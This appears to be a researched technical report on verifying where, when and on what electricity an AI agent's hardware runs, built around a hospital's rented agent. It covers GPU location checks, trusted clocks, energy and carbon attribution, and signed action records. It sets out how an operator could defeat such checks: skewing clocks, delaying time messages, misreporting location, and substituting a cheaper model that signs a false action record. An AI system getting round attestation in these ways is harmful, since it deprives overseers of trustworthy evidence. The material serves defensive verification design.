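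According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres reliably. It could confirm that a hospital's agent runs in the Frankfurt area, but not whether it runs in a guarded data centre or a nearby garage.

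CSET concludes that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. Leads are enough for a regulator, because an official investigates each one before acting. The hospital's server has to decide within seconds, without an investigation, so it needs a stricter limit on the reply time.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

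NVIDIA already has software on many of the chips that regulators want to locate. It designed Fleet Intelligence mainly to help owners of many GPUs keep them working. On each server, the owner installs a small monitoring program that reads figures such as temperature, power use and error counts and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud service. The program can't change the server's settings, and its source code is public.

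The service also checks whether each GPU is genuine. The monitoring program sends the GPU's signed measurements to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service once a day, or whenever the owner asks.

Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of NVIDIA data-centre GPUs but supports attestation only on the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can report the temperature of an H100 or H200, for instance, but can't prove that either is genuine, even though GPUs of that generation can sign reports in confidential mode.

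NVIDIA has published much less about location. In its technical description, the company mentions "compute zones", which are only labels for groups of servers that the owner enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. In November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, and said that customers could use it to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time.

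EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the system judges location from server data and communication delays. This fits Avellar and Grunewald's account that NVIDIA was developing a method that times replies to its own servers. But NVIDIA's descriptions don't give the positions of those servers, the longest acceptable reply time or the margin of error, so an outsider can't calculate how far a GPU could be from a server. The descriptions also don't explain whether the GPU signs the timed reply, and if it doesn't, another machine could answer in its place.

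The hospital could ask its operator for a Fleet Intelligence report. The integrity result would be useful if it came directly from NVIDIA, but the hospital would have to trust NVIDIA's undisclosed method for determining location. A landmark whose position and timing the hospital can check would be better evidence of location.

### The chip, its user and the data

Even a perfect location check shows only where the chip is. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips remotely through a data centre in Indonesia. A landmark in Indonesia would have located those chips correctly, but the result would not have shown that their user was in China. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, makes the same point about a GPU in Singapore, which might be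 serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

To find out who is using a chip, a checker needs other evidence, such as the cloud company's customer records or the credentials the user presented. This evidence can also mislead, because a customer in one country can rent a server for someone in another.

The hospital has a similar problem with its data. A server in Frankfurt might pass the timing check every minute while the agent sends parts of a patient's file to a translation service in another country. Backups and logs may go elsewhere too, and an administrator abroad may be able to read them remotely. A confidential virtual machine keeps the operator from reading the records in its memory, but not from reading what the agent sends out. The hospital would have to limit which addresses the agent can contact, measure the software that enforces the limit, and ask for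 separate location evidence from each outside service that receives records.

The agent's actions may take effect in yet another place. From the same server in Frankfurt, it could order medicine from a pharmacy in Norway or change an appointment at a clinic in Switzerland. The chip's location would not reveal either action, but a record of the agent's requests would show which pharmacy or clinic it contacted.

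## Proving when an action takes place

A record of an order to a pharmacy is more useful if it shows when the agent placed the order. The hospital's one-minute rule requires fresh evidence, which the hospital can check by measuring elapsed time. A permission that expires at 17:00 on 31 March and an hourly electricity record both require the calendar date and time. If a patient withdraws consent on the same afternoon that the agent opens her file, the hospital needs to know which happened first, and it may be able to prove that without knowing the exact time of either.

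The rented server's clock can't settle any of these questions, because the operator can set it. The operator could turn it back a day to make an expired permission look valid. Running the agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't automatically help, because a TEE's protection doesn't cover the operating system's timestamps (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023, *Triad*). Asking the model doesn't help either, because its only sources for the date are its training data and text the operator supplies.

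### Timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers

RFC 9334 describes three ways to show that evidence is fresh. With a timestamp, the machine signs the time along with its measurements, and the verifier compares that time with its own clock. One message is enough, and anyone who reads the evidence later can see the date. But both clocks have to be right, and the RFC notes that many TEEs have no clock inside the protected area.

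A machine that uses a nonce doesn't need a clock, but the exchange takes an extra round trip, and the checking party has to remember each nonce until the answer arrives. IETF's *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs* (2026) requires the nonce to come from the relying party or the verifier, because a machine that chose its own could have prepared the evidence weeks earlier. When Sokolov replayed an old quote from an emulated TPM against a new nonce, the checker returned "Expired". It returned "Contested" for a changed model measurement. The hospital can respond to an expired quote by asking for a new one.

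An epoch identifier is a value that a distributor sends to every machine and verifier at regular intervals. Each machine includes the latest one in its evidence. Only the distributor needs a clock, and a verifier that checks 10,000 servers stores a few identifiers instead of 10,000 nonces. Messages don't arrive everywhere at once, so the verifier usually accepts the previous identifier as well as the current one. If the distributor sends one every 30 seconds, evidence can be almost 60 seconds old and still pass, not counting network delay.

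| Method | Who needs a correct clock | Cost | How an attacker could mislead the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The machine and the verifier | Keeping the clocks in step | Change the machine's clock |
| Nonce | Nobody, although the checking party needs a stopwatch | A round trip and a stored nonce for each check | Predict the nonce |
| Epoch identifier | The distributor | Running the distributor | Delay new identifiers, so that old evidence still looks current |

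Signatures and sequence numbers can expose a forged or missing identifier, but they can't expose a late one.

### What a nonce leaves open

The hospital's clock might show the following times for one request.

| Hospital's clock | Event |
|---|---|
| Unknown | The machine hashes the model |
| 14:32:00 | The hospital sends a nonce |
| Between 14:32:00 and 14:32:02 | The chip signs the evidence |
| 14:32:02 | The evidence arrives |
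| 14:32:05 | The verdict arrives, and the hospital releases the records |

Suppose the hospital's clock is an hour slow, so that the first message really went out at 15:32. The check still passes, because the hospital only subtracts one clock reading from another. The evidence contains a random number, the nonce, but no date. An auditor who reads it a year later can tell that the chip signed after someone generated the nonce, but has to trust the hospital about when that was.

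The first row is a separate problem. Birkholz and colleagues show how a verifier can bound the age of a measurement by adding two intervals:

age ≤ (time from sending the nonce to checking the evidence) + (time from measuring to signing)

The verifier times the first interval itself, but the machine has to report the second. To report it accurately, the machine needs a counter that runs at a known speed and that the operator can't change. The counter doesn't need to track the date.

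### Counters inside the machine

A quote from a TPM 2.0 chip includes how many milliseconds the chip has counted while powered and how many times it has reset. If the millisecond count rises by 60,000 between two quotes and the number of resets stays the same, a minute has passed by the TPM's clock and the server hasn't rebooted. The owner can move the clock forward but not back. The clock stops when the power is off, so it can't give the date on its own.

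*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker can misconfigure a TPM so that its clock runs up to 32.5% fast or slow. At the slow extreme, 89 seconds pass while the TPM counts 60. Getting a verified timestamp from the chip also takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

Intel and AMD processors have a much faster time-stamp counter, which software can read with one instruction. On an ordinary virtual machine, the software sees

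value = raw count × ratio + offset

and the hypervisor controls both the ratio and the offset. By halving the ratio, it could make a minute look like 30 seconds. Dadhania (2023), in *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*, describes an optional feature that stores both numbers in the virtual machine's encrypted memory. The hypervisor chooses the frequency before launch and Dadhania's *x86/sev* patches for Linux rely on its being unable to change the settings afterwards. If the hypervisor tries to intercept a reading, the virtual machine should shut itself down, according to Dadhania (2025). The setting that turns the feature on is part of the processor's starting state, which the launch measurement normally covers, so a verifier should be able to insist on it.

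A clock protected from the hypervisor can still be inaccurate. Linux at first used a nominal frequency that was typically about 0.2% off, until a later *x86/sev* patch by Dadhania corrected it. The error is negligible over a minute but adds up to almost three minutes a day.

Intel (2025) specifies that under TDX, the counter starts at zero when the host creates the virtual machine and only counts up. The host chooses the counter's frequency at creation, and the TDX module reports it to the virtual machine. Christopherson (2026) proposed in *x86/tdx* that Linux always use the reported frequency, to avoid relying on one from the hypervisor. The module can also supply a calendar date, but it calculates the date from the host's input, and Intel warns against trusting it.

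Intel's security guide for Linux under TDX recommends turning off another clock that the host supplies. The setting is on the kernel's command line, so it appears in the measurements. The guide also warns that the host controls the timer that wakes software at a chosen moment. An agent whose permission is about to expire should therefore read the counter before it acts rather than wait for the timer. Even then, the hypervisor can pause the virtual machine just after the reading, as Asad and colleagues note for SEV-SNP, so a correct reading may be out of date when the agent acts.

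### Getting the date from outside

These counters measure elapsed time. *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, notes that trusted timers for TEEs don't include a secure way to synchronise with the outside world. Intel recommends an authenticated time server for synchronisation.

Most computers get the time through the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The machine records when it sends a request (T1) and when the reply arrives (T4), and the server records when it receives the request (T2) and when it answers (T3). The machine then corrects its clock by

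θ = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2

The formula assumes that both messages take the same time. If the machine's clock is already right and each message takes 20 milliseconds, the four times are 0, 20, 20 and 40, and the correction is zero. If the operator delays the request by four seconds, the times become 0, 4,020, 4,020 and 4,040, and the machine sets its clock two seconds fast.

Network Time Security (NTS) authenticates the server's replies, so the operator can't forge them but can still delay them. The resulting clock error can't exceed half the round trip. A machine with a protected counter can time the exchange and discard slow replies. If it accepts only round trips under 100 milliseconds, delays can shift its clock by at most 50 milliseconds.

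NTS doesn't help if the time server is dishonest. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) addresses this with a protocol in which the machine sends a nonce and the server signs it along with the time and an error bound. A reply of 14:32:00 with a bound of three seconds puts the time between 14:31:57 and 14:32:03. The machine can then query a second server with a nonce derived from the first reply, which shows that the second server signed after the first. If the second server answers 14:20:00 with the same bound, at least one of them is wrong. Anyone can verify the contradiction from the signed replies, but it takes further evidence to tell which server was wrong. In March 2026, the draft was in the queue for publication as an experimental specification.

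A timestamp token, in the format of RFC 3161, does a different job. An independent authority receives the hash of a document and signs it together with the date. This proves that the document existed by then, but an operator could get a new token today for a quote from last year. To fix the date from both sides, the machine could combine a token with a signed time:

1. It gets a signed time from a Roughtime server, say 14:31:58.
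2. It includes a hash of that reply, together with the hospital's nonce, in the evidence the chip signs.
3. It sends a hash of the evidence to a timestamp authority, whose token says 14:32:03.

The chip must have signed between those two times, give or take each service's error. An auditor could confirm this a year later without trusting the hospital's or the operator's clock. A recent token could also be used in the first step, and *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz et al., 2023) includes one among its examples.

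### How well trusted clocks have worked

Triad, built by Fernandez and colleagues, runs clocks in a group of enclaves (small protected programs) on machines with Intel's SGX. The operating system can interrupt an enclave and change its counter before it resumes, so after each interruption the enclave requests the time from another enclave, or from a remote time server if none can answer. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) found that the clocks drifted at about ten times NTP's standard tolerance of 15 parts per million. A more serious flaw is that enclaves adopt the time of whichever clock is furthest ahead, so one compromised machine can move the clocks on all the others forward.

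In TriHaRd, enclaves compare their clocks without copying each other's time. An enclave provides timestamps only while its clock agrees with the time server and with enough of the group. It checks with the group again after every interruption, and at least every 1.5 seconds. In tests with three enclaves, the clocks stayed within a millisecond of the reference. When Bettinger and colleagues tried to slow one clock, its error stayed below 130 microseconds, but its enclave could provide timestamps only 60% of the time. A similar attack on Triad slowed the clock by 93 milliseconds every second.

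| Clock | Rate error | Error after a minute | Error after a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriHaRd, no attack | 0.3 parts per million | 0.02 ms | 26 ms |
| NTP's tolerance | 15 parts per million | 0.9 ms | 1.3 s |
| SEV-SNP counter before the correction | 0.2% | 0.12 s | 173 s |
| Triad under attack | 9.3% | 5.6 s | 2.2 hours |
| Misconfigured TPM | 32.5% | 19.5 s | 7.8 hours |

The daily figures apply only if nothing resets the clock. TriHaRd assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the machines, but the hospital's operator might control all of them. A virtual machine with a protected counter and an authenticated time server doesn't depend on that assumption, but more of its software has to be trustworthy.

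### Applying the 60-second limit

Suppose the machine puts a timestamp in its evidence. Its clock and the verifier's may differ by up to 2 seconds, and the verdict may take up to 5 seconds to reach the hospital's record server, which acts at once. When the server releases the records, the evidence may therefore be up to 7 seconds older than it appeared to be when the verifier checked it. To ensure that the evidence is no more than 60 seconds old at release, the verifier has to refuse any that appears to be more than 53 seconds old.

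In the following cases, the verifier's clock reads 14:32:00.

| Timestamp in the evidence | Apparent age | Possible age at release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:31:20 | 40 s | 38–47 s | Release |
| 14:31:07 | 53 s | 51–60 s | Release |
| 14:31:05 | 55 s | 53–62 s | Refuse, because it may be too old |
| 14:30:55 | 65 s | 63–72 s | Refuse, because it is certainly too old |
| 14:32:03 | −3 s | None | Refuse, because a clock is off by more than 2 s |

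Birkholz and colleagues suggest a threshold large enough to allow for the difference between the clocks, which here would mean accepting evidence that appears to be up to 62 seconds old. That avoids rejecting legitimate machines, but it could let the hospital release records on evidence that is actually 69 seconds old.

With a nonce, the record server can time everything on its own clock, so the 2-second difference doesn't matter. The server refuses if more than 60 seconds have passed since it sent the nonce. Even if the nonce, the evidence, the forwarded copy and the verdict each take 5 seconds to arrive, and signing takes one more, the total is 21 seconds. The hospital should use a nonce for its one-minute rule and keep timestamps for expiry dates and audits.

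An expiry time needs a similar margin. Suppose the agent's permission to order medicine ends at 17:00:00 on the pharmacy's clock. The agent's clock may be 2 seconds slow, and an order may take 5 seconds to arrive, so the agent must not send one after 16:59:53 by its own clock. If the permission starts at 09:00:00, the agent should wait until its clock reads 09:00:02, in case it is 2 seconds fast.

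Clock error also limits how well timestamps can show the order of events. If the agent records opening a patient's file at 14:31:59, and the hospital records the patient withdrawing consent at 14:32:00, either could have happened first. Hashes can settle the order without a clock. If the agent's record contains a hash of the hospital's withdrawal entry, the agent made the record after the patient withdrew consent. If the withdrawal entry contains a hash of the agent's record, the agent had already opened the file.

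## Proving what electricity the hardware runs on

The hospital would prefer its agent to run on low-carbon electricity. A chip can report how much power it draws, but even a perfect meter on the server couldn't identify the source, because power stations feed a shared grid and electricity from a wind farm is identical to electricity from a coal plant. The hospital would need other evidence of how the electricity was generated.

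### Four claims about one task

Suppose a task uses 30 watt-hours (Wh), and the local grid gets eight-ninths of its electricity from hydro and nuclear plants, which emit no carbon dioxide as they run, and one-ninth from gas plants, which emit 450 grams per kilowatt-hour (kWh). The grid's average carbon intensity is then 450 / 9 = 50 g/kWh. If the hydro and nuclear plants are already at full output, a gas plant has to supply any extra demand. The data centre's owner may also have a contract with a wind farm. An operator could use these facts to make four different claims.

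| Claim | Calculation | Result | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy the task used | Meter readings | 30 Wh | Trustworthy readings and a fair way to share them |
| Average emissions of the local grid | 0.03 kWh × 50 g | 1.5 g | The machine's location, the time and the grid's published data |
| Extra emissions caused by the added demand | 0.03 kWh × 450 g | 13.5 g | A model of which plants respond to demand |
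| Clean power bought under contract | 0.03 kWh × 0 g | 0 g | The contract and its certificates |

Companies normally report the second and fourth claims side by side. The Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, whose rules for corporate emissions are the most widely used, requires two figures for purchased electricity. The location-based figure uses the grid's average emissions, and the market-based figure uses the company's electricity purchases. *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (GHG Protocol, 2026) defines both methods.

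The method used to account for electricity can greatly change the emissions attributed to a prompt. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's electricity in 2024 averaged 345 g CO2e/kWh based on the local grids, but 94 g CO2e/kWh after counting the company's clean-energy purchases. A prompt that uses 0.24 Wh therefore accounts for 0.083 g CO2e by the first method or 0.023 g by the second.

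Nobody can measure a task's extra emissions directly, because they are the difference between actual emissions and what emissions would have been without the task. GHG Protocol (2026) has consulted separately on how to account for them.

The grid average is the easiest carbon figure for the hospital to check. Once the hospital has evidence of the server's location and the time, it can look up the figure without asking the operator.

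### Estimating the energy of one task

The energy figure usually starts with readings from the GPU's own sensors. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs, some against an external meter, and found an error of about 5% in the reported power. On the A100 and H100, the sensor sampled only 25% of the running time. One short program on an A100 appeared to draw anything from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which part of it the sensor sampled.

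A running total of energy avoids some of these problems. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) subtract the GPU's energy counter at the start of a job from its value at the end, because the GPU's power readings are averages over one second. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) found this counter on data-centre cards but not on most workstation and consumer cards. The paper's software records how it obtained each energy figure and never treats a zero as a measurement, since a broken counter would otherwise make a program look more efficient than it is.

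#### Sharing a GPU's energy between customers

A busy GPU answers many requests at once, so its energy use has to be divided among them. Suppose a GPU uses 50 joules to answer either of two requests alone, but 80 joules to answer both together. Whichever request is counted first adds 50 joules, and the other adds 30. Averaging over both orders gives each request 40 joules, which is its Shapley value.

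Operators often divide the energy in proportion to token count instead. If one request has 3,000 tokens, mostly in a long prompt, and the other has 1,000, they are assigned 60 and 20 joules. This assigns a quarter of the energy to the wrong request. *JouleShare* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an average error of about that size across 16 combinations of model and workload. The researchers measured every possible subset of eight requests, which took 255 runs per group, and used the results to train a simple formula. The formula cut the error by 74% for fixed batches and 61% when requests arrived continuously.

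*JouleShare* subtracts the GPU's idle power, so an operator needs another rule for dividing that power among customers. An operator that wants one agent to look efficient could choose rules that assign more of the energy to other customers.

Energy per token varies with the length of the answer, so a published per-token figure cannot replace measuring the task. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran a small model on an H200 and increased the length of its answers from 10 tokens to 512. Energy per token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules because the fixed amount of energy used to read the prompt was spread over more tokens. The total for the batch of 16 requests still rose from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules.

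#### The rest of the server and the building

GPU sensors miss much of the electricity that an agent uses. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as *JouleShare*, measured a server with two Blackwell GPUs. The server drew an average of 1,406 watts while an agent worked on programming tasks, and the GPUs accounted for 785 watts (56%) of that. When the agent ran tests and other tools, the GPUs' power fell from about 800 watts to 150, but the CPUs stayed busy. Across three kinds of work, GPU readings missed 41–45% of the server's energy.

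Some machines provide energy readings only for the GPU. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) probed seven possible energy interfaces on the ASUS Ascent GX10, a desktop AI computer, and found that only the GPU's worked. On machines with several sensors, the readings also depend on where the sensors are. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reports that sensors on a supercomputer's circuit boards gave higher readings than those on its chips, because the board sensors measure power before some of it is lost in the final voltage conversion.

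Cooling and power conversion in the building also use electricity. Data centres express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use. Google's average is 1.09. Elsworth and colleagues also count servers kept idle in case demand rises. They estimate that Google's median text prompt uses 0.24 Wh: 0.14 Wh for the AI chips, 0.06 Wh for the host's processor and memory, 0.02 Wh for idle machines and 0.02 Wh for overhead. Counting only the AI chips, and only at the most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 Wh.

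An estimate for the hospital's task might go as follows. The figures are illustrative, apart from the 56% GPU share.

| Step | Result | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Read the energy used by all the server's GPUs during the task | 61.2 Wh | The sensor, by about 5%, or more if software samples the power at intervals |
| Take the task's share, here a quarter | 15.3 Wh | The sharing rule, which can misplace a quarter of the energy |
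| Divide by 0.56 to include the rest of the server | 27.3 Wh | A different server or workload |
| Multiply by a PUE of 1.1 | 30 Wh | A yearly average applied to a hot afternoon |
| Multiply by a grid intensity of 50 g/kWh | 1.5 g | The wrong grid or hour, or an average used for extra emissions |
| Or multiply by 600 g/kWh | 18 g | The same |

The carbon estimates for the two grids differ by a factor of 12, far more than the likely error in the energy figure. If the operator misreports the server's location, careful power measurements won't correct the resulting error in the carbon estimate.

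Real agents can use much more than 30 Wh. A programming task on the two-GPU server took about 830 Wh (2,989 kJ). That server handled one task at a time and used 63 times as much energy per output token as when it was busy with many ordinary requests. The researchers had no external meter to check the total and tested only one server and one model.

#### Which readings a machine could sign

All these readings are self-reports unless something protects them from the operator. Software in a confidential virtual machine could read the GPU's counter through the measured driver and put a hash of the reading in the free field of the CPU's report. The whole-server figure comes from the baseboard management controller, a separate computer that the operator administers, and the cooling figure comes from the building. On a server like the one with two GPUs, the hospital might get signed evidence for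 a little over half the electricity and would have to trust the operator about the rest.

### Software Carbon Intensity for AI

Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) describes a standard way to turn such estimates into a score:

score = (E × I + M) / R

E is the energy used, I is the carbon intensity of the local grid, and M is a share of the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware. R is the unit of work, which for an agent is one run of its workflow. The method is an AI version of the international standard ISO/IEC 21031. The Green Software Foundation published it in early 2026.

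Suppose that making the server emitted 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, that it lasts five years, and that the task uses a quarter of it for two minutes. The task's share of the hardware is

M = 4,000,000 g × (2 / 2,628,000 minutes) × ¼ = 0.76 g

The 30 Wh task then scores about 2.3 g on the cleaner grid and 18.8 g on the dirtier one. Manufacturing accounts for a third of the lower score.

A company can't improve its score by buying carbon offsets, but it can choose between average and marginal intensity (the intensity of the extra generation), and the foundation acknowledges that this choice significantly affects the score. Manufacturers also rarely publish the data needed for M. Above all, companies calculate their own scores, and no rule requires an independent check. The foundation concedes that energy alone is easier to verify, which is one argument for disclosure laws that require companies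 to report kilowatt-hours instead of carbon.

### Certificates and hourly matching

A company that claims to buy clean power usually relies on energy certificates. For each megawatt-hour (MWh) that a registered plant generates, an issuing body creates one certificate, called a guarantee of origin in the EU and a renewable energy certificate in the United States. The plant's owner can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. When a buyer uses the certificate to support a claim, the registry cancels it so that nobody can use it again.

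Under annual matching, a company adds up its certificates and its electricity use for the year and compares the totals. A certificate from a sunny afternoon in June can then cover a night in December. Hourly matching compares the two within each hour and ignores any surplus:

hourly match = sum of the smaller of use and clean generation in each hour / total use

Suppose a data centre uses 10 MWh every hour and buys 240 MWh of solar power, generated evenly over eight hours.

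| | Eight sunny hours | Other 16 hours | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 80 MWh | 160 MWh | 240 MWh |
| Solar power bought | 240 MWh | 0 MWh | 240 MWh |
| Matched in the same hour | 80 MWh | 0 MWh | 80 MWh |

The operator's solar purchases match 100% of the site's electricity use over the day, but only 80 / 240 = 33% when matched hour by hour. If the hospital's agent works at two in the morning, none of its electricity is matched, although the operator can truthfully say that it bought enough solar power to equal the day's total use.

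Buying twice as much solar would leave the hourly figure at 33%. A battery could move the 160 MWh surplus into the night. If it loses 10% of that energy, it delivers 144 MWh and raises the hourly match to 93%. *Google-backed pilot demonstrates hourly carbon accounting for US BESS using granular certificates* (Bonner, 2026) describes a Google-sponsored pilot that showed how certificates can follow stored power from one hour to another.

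Even a perfect hourly match doesn't show that the purchase reduced emissions. The certificates might come from a dam that has run for 50 years and would have generated the same power anyway. For this reason, some companies that responded to GHG Protocol's consultation wanted claims limited to newer projects.

### Hourly certificates in 2026

A granular certificate records the hour, or a shorter period, in which electricity was generated. Ordinary European certificates are less precise, and EEX (2025), an energy exchange, describes monthly issuance as the market standard. Argus Media's *Market eyes grid balance as Europe tests granular GOOs* (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which three Irish suppliers received hourly certificates for selected plants and cancelled them against their customers' use in April. The trial used a test version of the registry and kept ordinary certificates alongside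 the hourly ones.

*A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Google was tracking clean energy with granular certificates and expanding their use. The Association of Issuing Bodies (AIB), whose members run Europe's certificate systems, has agreed a new message format that will let certificates carry much more data (AIB, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). But S&P Global reports that small companies lack the computing capacity to handle hourly data, and that traders may need separate logins to issue, transfer and redeem certificates. Whether an operator can supply hourly evidence may therefore depend on which country it is in.

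Reporting rules are changing more slowly. The GHG Protocol proposed that large organisations match their certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, and that the clean power come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to them. Smaller organisations could continue with annual matching. Companies without hourly data could use a standard load profile, a typical daily pattern of use. A profile might be good enough for a corporate report, but it doesn't show when a particular server was busy.

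The GHG Protocol's consultation on Scope 2 reporting ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Support for hourly matching was low, especially among companies and industry groups. Critics feared that the cost would drive buyers out of the voluntary market, while supporters argued that claims should reflect when and where companies use power. Linklaters' *GHG Protocol consults on changes to Scope 2 emissions reporting* points out that certificates could become scarce at night.

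In July 2026, the GHG Protocol's standards board asked for more work on several market-based methods instead of approving the proposal. In *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026), Argus Media expected a second consultation later that year and a new standard in 2027. Wright's *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (2026) reports that the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets rules for corporate climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour.

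### Signing the generator's meter

A certificate is only as reliable as the generation data behind it. In *Hardware-Rooted Attestation Tokens for Electricity Generation*, Chursin (2026) proposes that a generator's meter produce signed evidence, much as a processor does. Chursin published it in July 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. It is not an IETF standard, and it expires in January 2027.

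The attester has two parts. A meter measures the electricity, and a secure element, a small tamper-resistant chip, signs the readings with a private key that never leaves the chip. Each signed token contains five required claims.

| Claim | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Device identifier | The secure element's serial number | Finds the right public key |
| Time | 14:01:00 | Places the generation in an hour |
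| Energy since the last token | 5,000 Wh | Gives the amount generated |
| Sequence number | 842 | Reveals missing or repeated tokens |
| Hash of the previous token | Hash of token 841 | Reveals changes to earlier tokens |

If somebody later raises the energy figure in token 841, its hash no longer matches the one stored in token 842. To make it harder to replace the whole chain, a separate program collects up to 65,536 tokens and builds a Merkle tree, combining their hashes in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, remains. Independent validators vote on the root, which goes on a public blockchain with the batch's total energy. Anyone can compare that total with the grid's records.

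A verifier then checks a single token in seven steps:

1. Obtain the token and the neighbouring hashes that connect it to the root. For a full batch, 16 hashes are enough.
2. Hash the token.
3. Combine that hash with the others to calculate a root.
4. Look up the published root for the batch.
5. Confirm that the two roots are the same.
6. Confirm that the period for challenging the batch, one hour by default, has passed without a successful challenge.
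7. Check the token's signature against the device's endorsed public key.

The verifier should also reject a token whose sequence number isn't higher than the last one from that device. Steps 4 and 5 may not work yet because, according to Chursin, the blockchain doesn't yet refer to the tree of meter readings. The current contract uses a separate tree that records who can claim the energy.

#### The link between the meter and the signer

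Chursin identifies the connection between the meter and the secure element as the weakest link. Many meters report energy as simple electrical pulses. An owner could replace the meter with a cheap pulse generator, and the secure element would sign the false readings and all seven checks would pass. In that case, Chursin writes, the evidence shows only that "this secure element reported this quantity".

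To prevent this, the meter should sign or otherwise authenticate each reading with its own key, and the secure element should check every one. A single check at installation isn't enough, because the owner could swap the meter afterward. If a check fails, the device must not issue a token for that period. Somebody could still tamper with the meter before it takes a reading, so inspectors need to seal and audit it. The device also needs an authenticated source of time, because with a false clock it could record afternoon solar power as night-time power.

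The required claims don't include the plant's fuel type or location. A genuine token from a coal plant would look the same as one from a solar farm, so the verifier must get the fuel type and location from whoever endorses the device. The proposal also has no step for canceling the ordinary certificate for the same megawatt-hour, so an owner could sell the same generation twice.

Chursin's tokens also stop at the generator. They show nothing about which data centre, server or agent used the electricity.

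### From the generator to the agent

To connect clean generation to the hospital's task, the operator would need evidence for each of these links:

1. An authenticated meter at the plant signs how much it generated in the hour, and a trusted party certifies the plant's fuel and location.
2. A registry issues one certificate for that generation and cancels it for the data centre's use in the same hour.
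3. Location evidence places the server on a grid that the plant can supply.
4. An independent meter records the data centre's total use, including cooling.
5. An auditable rule divides that total between servers and tasks, so that all the shares together don't exceed the meter reading.
6. A signed record connects the task's share to the attested machine and the agent's run.

The fifth link would involve a lot of bookkeeping, because a 1 MWh certificate could cover more than 33,000 tasks of 30 Wh each, and the operator must not promise the same part of it to two customers.

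Even the complete chain would prove only that the data centre had the sole claim to enough clean power on its grid in that hour to match its use. It would not prove that this power reached the hardware, because electricity from all sources mixes on the grid.

The evidence would also arrive too late for the hospital's server, which has to decide within seconds. Chursin's default challenge period alone lasts an hour, and ordinary European certificates take weeks. Since the hospital only prefers low-carbon power, it could choose between approved machines by the current average carbon intensity of their grids and check the operator's certificates afterwards.

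### When the power comes from the site

A data centre with its own generators and no grid connection avoids the mixing problem. If a solar farm and a battery are its only sources, and the battery charges only from the solar farm, all its electricity is solar. An inspector can confirm the wiring, and nobody needs a certificate to trace the power.

Most sites would probably keep a grid connection as well. Then the operator needs meters on the generators, the battery and the connection, and the readings have to balance:

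site use = on-site generation + grid imports − exports + battery discharge − battery charging

If the site uses 10 MWh in an hour while its solar panels generate 6 and the grid supplies 4, then 60% of its power is solar. But hourly totals can hide electricity drawn from the grid within the hour. Suppose the site uses 5 MWh in each half-hour, and the panels generate 12 MWh in the first and nothing in the second. The site exports 7 MWh and then imports 5, so the grid supplies half its electricity, even though the panels generated more in the hour than the site used. Readings every minute would show this.

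When power is generated on site, the operator may own the meters at both ends, so independent sealing and signing become more important. On-site power isn't necessarily clean, since many generators burn gas or diesel. If the operator sells the certificates from its solar panels, it can no longer count that electricity as clean in its market-based figure, even if the power went straight from the panels to the servers.

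## Tying the evidence to an action before it is taken

Suppose the operator has two servers. One runs the approved model in a confidential virtual machine in Frankfurt and answers the hospital's nonce with a valid quote. The other runs a cheaper model, which orders the wrong dose of a drug. The second server's software then signs an action record (an entry stating what an agent did, on whose authority and with what result) that falsely names the approved model. The hospital receives a valid quote and a correctly signed record from the same minute, but neither shows that they came from different machines.

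The operator's software holds the key that signed the record, and the quote describes the state of a machine but doesn't mention a drug. To connect them, the attested machine has to put a hash of the action in the field that already carries the hospital's nonce:

signed field = H(nonce ‖ action)

If somebody changes the dose afterwards, the hash that the hospital calculates from the order no longer matches the signed one.

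### Sokolov's experiment

Sokolov tried a version of this that ties the evidence to an action's outcome. The experiment ran on one workstation with swtpm, a TPM emulator. A simulated boot extended four registers, one of which held a stand-in for the model's measurement. Sokolov then wrote a synthetic action record, hashed its outcome and combined the hash with a fresh nonce in the quote's qualifying data, the TPM's equivalent of the free field in AMD's and Intel's reports. A small program checked the signature, the qualifying data and the registers.

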